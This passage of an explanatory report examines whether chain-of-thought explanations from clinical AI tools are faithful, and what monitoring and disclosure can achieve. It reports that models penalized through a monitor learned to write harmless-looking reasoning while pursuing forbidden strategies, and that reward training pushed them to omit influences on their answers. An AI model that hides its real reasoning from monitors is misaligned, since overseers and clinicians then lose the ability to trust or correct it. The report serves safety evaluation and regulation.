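Testing the tool on rare diseases takes more cases than this. If the hospital tested it on 20 records of patients with a torn aorta and it caught every case, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The developer or a group of hospitals would have to pool records to get a more precise estimate.

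Li and colleagues propose a *licensing statement* for reporting such results. It lists the claimed property, what the tester could see, and whether each link in the argument is supported by evidence, unsupported or only assumed. A conclusion is licensed if every link is supported, conditionally licensed if some links are only assumed, and not licensed if any link is unsupported.

Here, the hospital could justifiably use the explanations as lists of findings to check, but not as records of how the tool reached its diagnoses, because 12 of the 18 explanations omitted the remark that had changed the answer. After hiding the triage field, and until it had repeated the test, the hospital could rely on the tool to avoid this error only conditionally, since a nurse might write the same opinion elsewhere in the notes.

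### What developers withhold and what they could disclose

Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation in a critical field should test its faithfulness and publish the results alongside the claim. They say it is still an open question which tests to run and which guarantees to require, so their proposal is closer to a reporting requirement than to a minimum standard of faithfulness.

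Providers make such reporting hard to verify when they withhold reasoning traces. The hospital could run all its tests on visible responses, but it could not tell whether the tool had noted the triage remark in its trace and then left it out of its response. It also could not run a monitor on the trace, a method that in earlier tests helped greatly with one model and little with another. A summary of the trace is an imperfect substitute. Li and colleagues point out that summarizing can remove hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, although their experiments did not measure this.

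Providers have reason to withhold traces because competitors could use them to train rival models, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final response leaves out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) therefore proposes giving access to traces only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. Several developers have already shared raw traces with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in a pilot risk assessment.

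Access to traces and to relevant details of the model's design is the first of five disclosures that Davies and Bearman recommend. The others are:

- how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4
- results from several kinds of faithfulness test, because no single test detects every fault
- the share of harmful behavior that escapes the monitoring system
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

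The last item matters because a monitor can succeed without getting any information from the reasoning. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false appeal to authority had changed the answer. A simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose, and concluded that reporting all five items is feasible because at least one company has reported each. Their ratings support this only in part, since all three companies got full marks for the comparison of monitors but none got more than "partial" for the other four items. In recent system cards, the safety reports published with new models, developers generally say that monitoring models reliably through their written reasoning is becoming harder.

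The proposal is about catching harmful behavior by AI agents, so a hospital could not use its figures to learn how often a model's stated reasoning omits the cause of a misdiagnosis. But medical regulators could adopt the same arrangement. An accredited laboratory could run clinical tests on the raw traces and publish the rates without releasing the traces.

### How training can make explanations less informative

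A developer that rewards a model for explanations graders like may teach it to leave out whatever they dislike. Suppose clinicians grade two explanations of the same wrong diagnosis. In one, the model admits that a triage remark influenced its answer, and in the other it gives only textbook reasons. If the clinicians prefer the second, training on their grades makes the model less likely to admit the influence but doesn't teach it to ignore such remarks.

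*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Chua and Evans's finding that models trained with rewards based on their written reasoning preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, for every model and type of hint tested. A regulator that required high clinician ratings could therefore make explanations less faithful, even as their medical content became more accurate.

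Penalizing a model for bad reasoning carries a similar risk. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers made a monitor's verdict part of the training reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing forbidden strategies. If the supplier of a hospital's diagnostic model penalized every reasoning trace that mentioned a patient's ethnicity, those mentions might disappear while ethnicity still affected the diagnoses.

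Outsiders would struggle to detect this kind of training. Davies and Bearman considered asking developers to disclose the pressure that training puts on the chain of thought. They gave the idea the highest score for how much it would reveal but the lowest for whether outsiders could verify it, and left it off their list. A medical regulator with the power to inspect a developer's training records could do more than a buyer.

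Some developers are trying to train models to reason faithfully. *CARE* (2026) keeps a medical rationale for training only if the model can reproduce its decision from the rationale alone. This removes rationales that don't lead to the stated diagnosis. But passing the test shows only that the rationale is sufficient for the decision, and a triage remark could still have shaped the rationale. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) aims to make the information that determines an answer pass through the written reasoning rather than bypass it, and calls early results promising.

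Training a model to be faithful can also conflict with training it to be correct. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that a model could improve when trained for either correctness or faithfulness alone, but learned little when trained for both at once. Barez and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to penalize inconsistent explanations succeeded only partly, and models often returned to plausible but unfaithful reasons on complex problems.

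A reward based on altered cases is safer than one based on how the text reads, because the model has to get the effect of a change right. The hospital should still keep its own test cases private, because if the developer trains on them, a good score may show only that the model has learned those cases.

### The case for demanding less

A patient with a heart attack benefits from a correct diagnosis whether or not the explanation is faithful. Clinicians have limited time, and hours spent testing explanations could go toward testing diagnoses on more patients. On this view, regulators should ask developers to validate outcomes, and hospitals should monitor how doctors use the tool, including when they override it and what they miss. This fits the reliabilist argument that a good record can justify trust without an account of how the answers are produced.

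*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii and Holinko, 2026) proposes basing trust on the design of the whole system instead of on the model's text. Fixed clinical rules would form the core, an AI assistant would check how they apply to the patient, and harder cases would go to stronger models or to people. The system would gain autonomy only in stages. The proposal is not evidence that such a system is safe, but the design would give a hospital safeguards that do not depend on the model describing its own reasoning correctly.

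Under this approach, explanations would serve as arguments to check. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical model could present the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible only if the doctor acts on evidence they have checked, not on the explanation itself. Even then, the model selects which evidence to present. The triage remark might lead the chest-pain tool to mention that the patient's pain follows meals and leave out the sweating. Each stated fact would pass the doctor's check, but the selection would still be misleading. Asking the tool for the strongest evidence against its diagnosis would help, although the triage remark might also weaken the case it presents.

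A weaker standard of faithfulness is therefore easiest to defend when a doctor has examined the patient and has time to look for what the stated reasoning leaves out. The reasoning must also be labeled accurately, for example as "Findings to check" rather than "Why the tool chose this diagnosis", because nobody has tested whether it explains the tool's choice.

### The case for demanding more

Barez and colleagues answer the objection that faithfulness is too strict a standard because people also rationalize. They argue that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined using other evidence, such as official documents and licensing, while users often accept a chain of thought without such a check. They also say that people do not normally train to separate their words from their thoughts, but developers can teach a model to do so, deliberately or by accident. Inspecting a model's internal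 activity also raises none of the legal and moral objections to inspecting a person's mind.

The point about training is the strongest. The contrast is less sharp than Barez and colleagues suggest, because doctors also learn to write notes that will satisfy insurers and courts. But a developer can apply the same pressure to every explanation a model writes, and then sell that model to hundreds of hospitals. The point about inspection shows that looking inside a model is permissible, but current methods can't verify most diagnoses.

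The need for stricter standards grows as doctors become less able to check the evidence. A tool might summarize thousands of pages that nobody else will read, or decide which patients a doctor sees first. Regulators could require such tools to meet minimum levels of predictability and resistance to known influences before they are sold, and repeat the tests after each update. Regulators could also require developers to keep the tools' traces and give investigators access to them after a serious error.

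A developer could avoid some of these requirements by claiming less for its explanations. If it labels them "findings to check", a regulator has little reason to demand proof that they describe the computation. But doctors may still read them as the model's reasons, so the developer should have to test whether doctors understand the label and use the tool accordingly.
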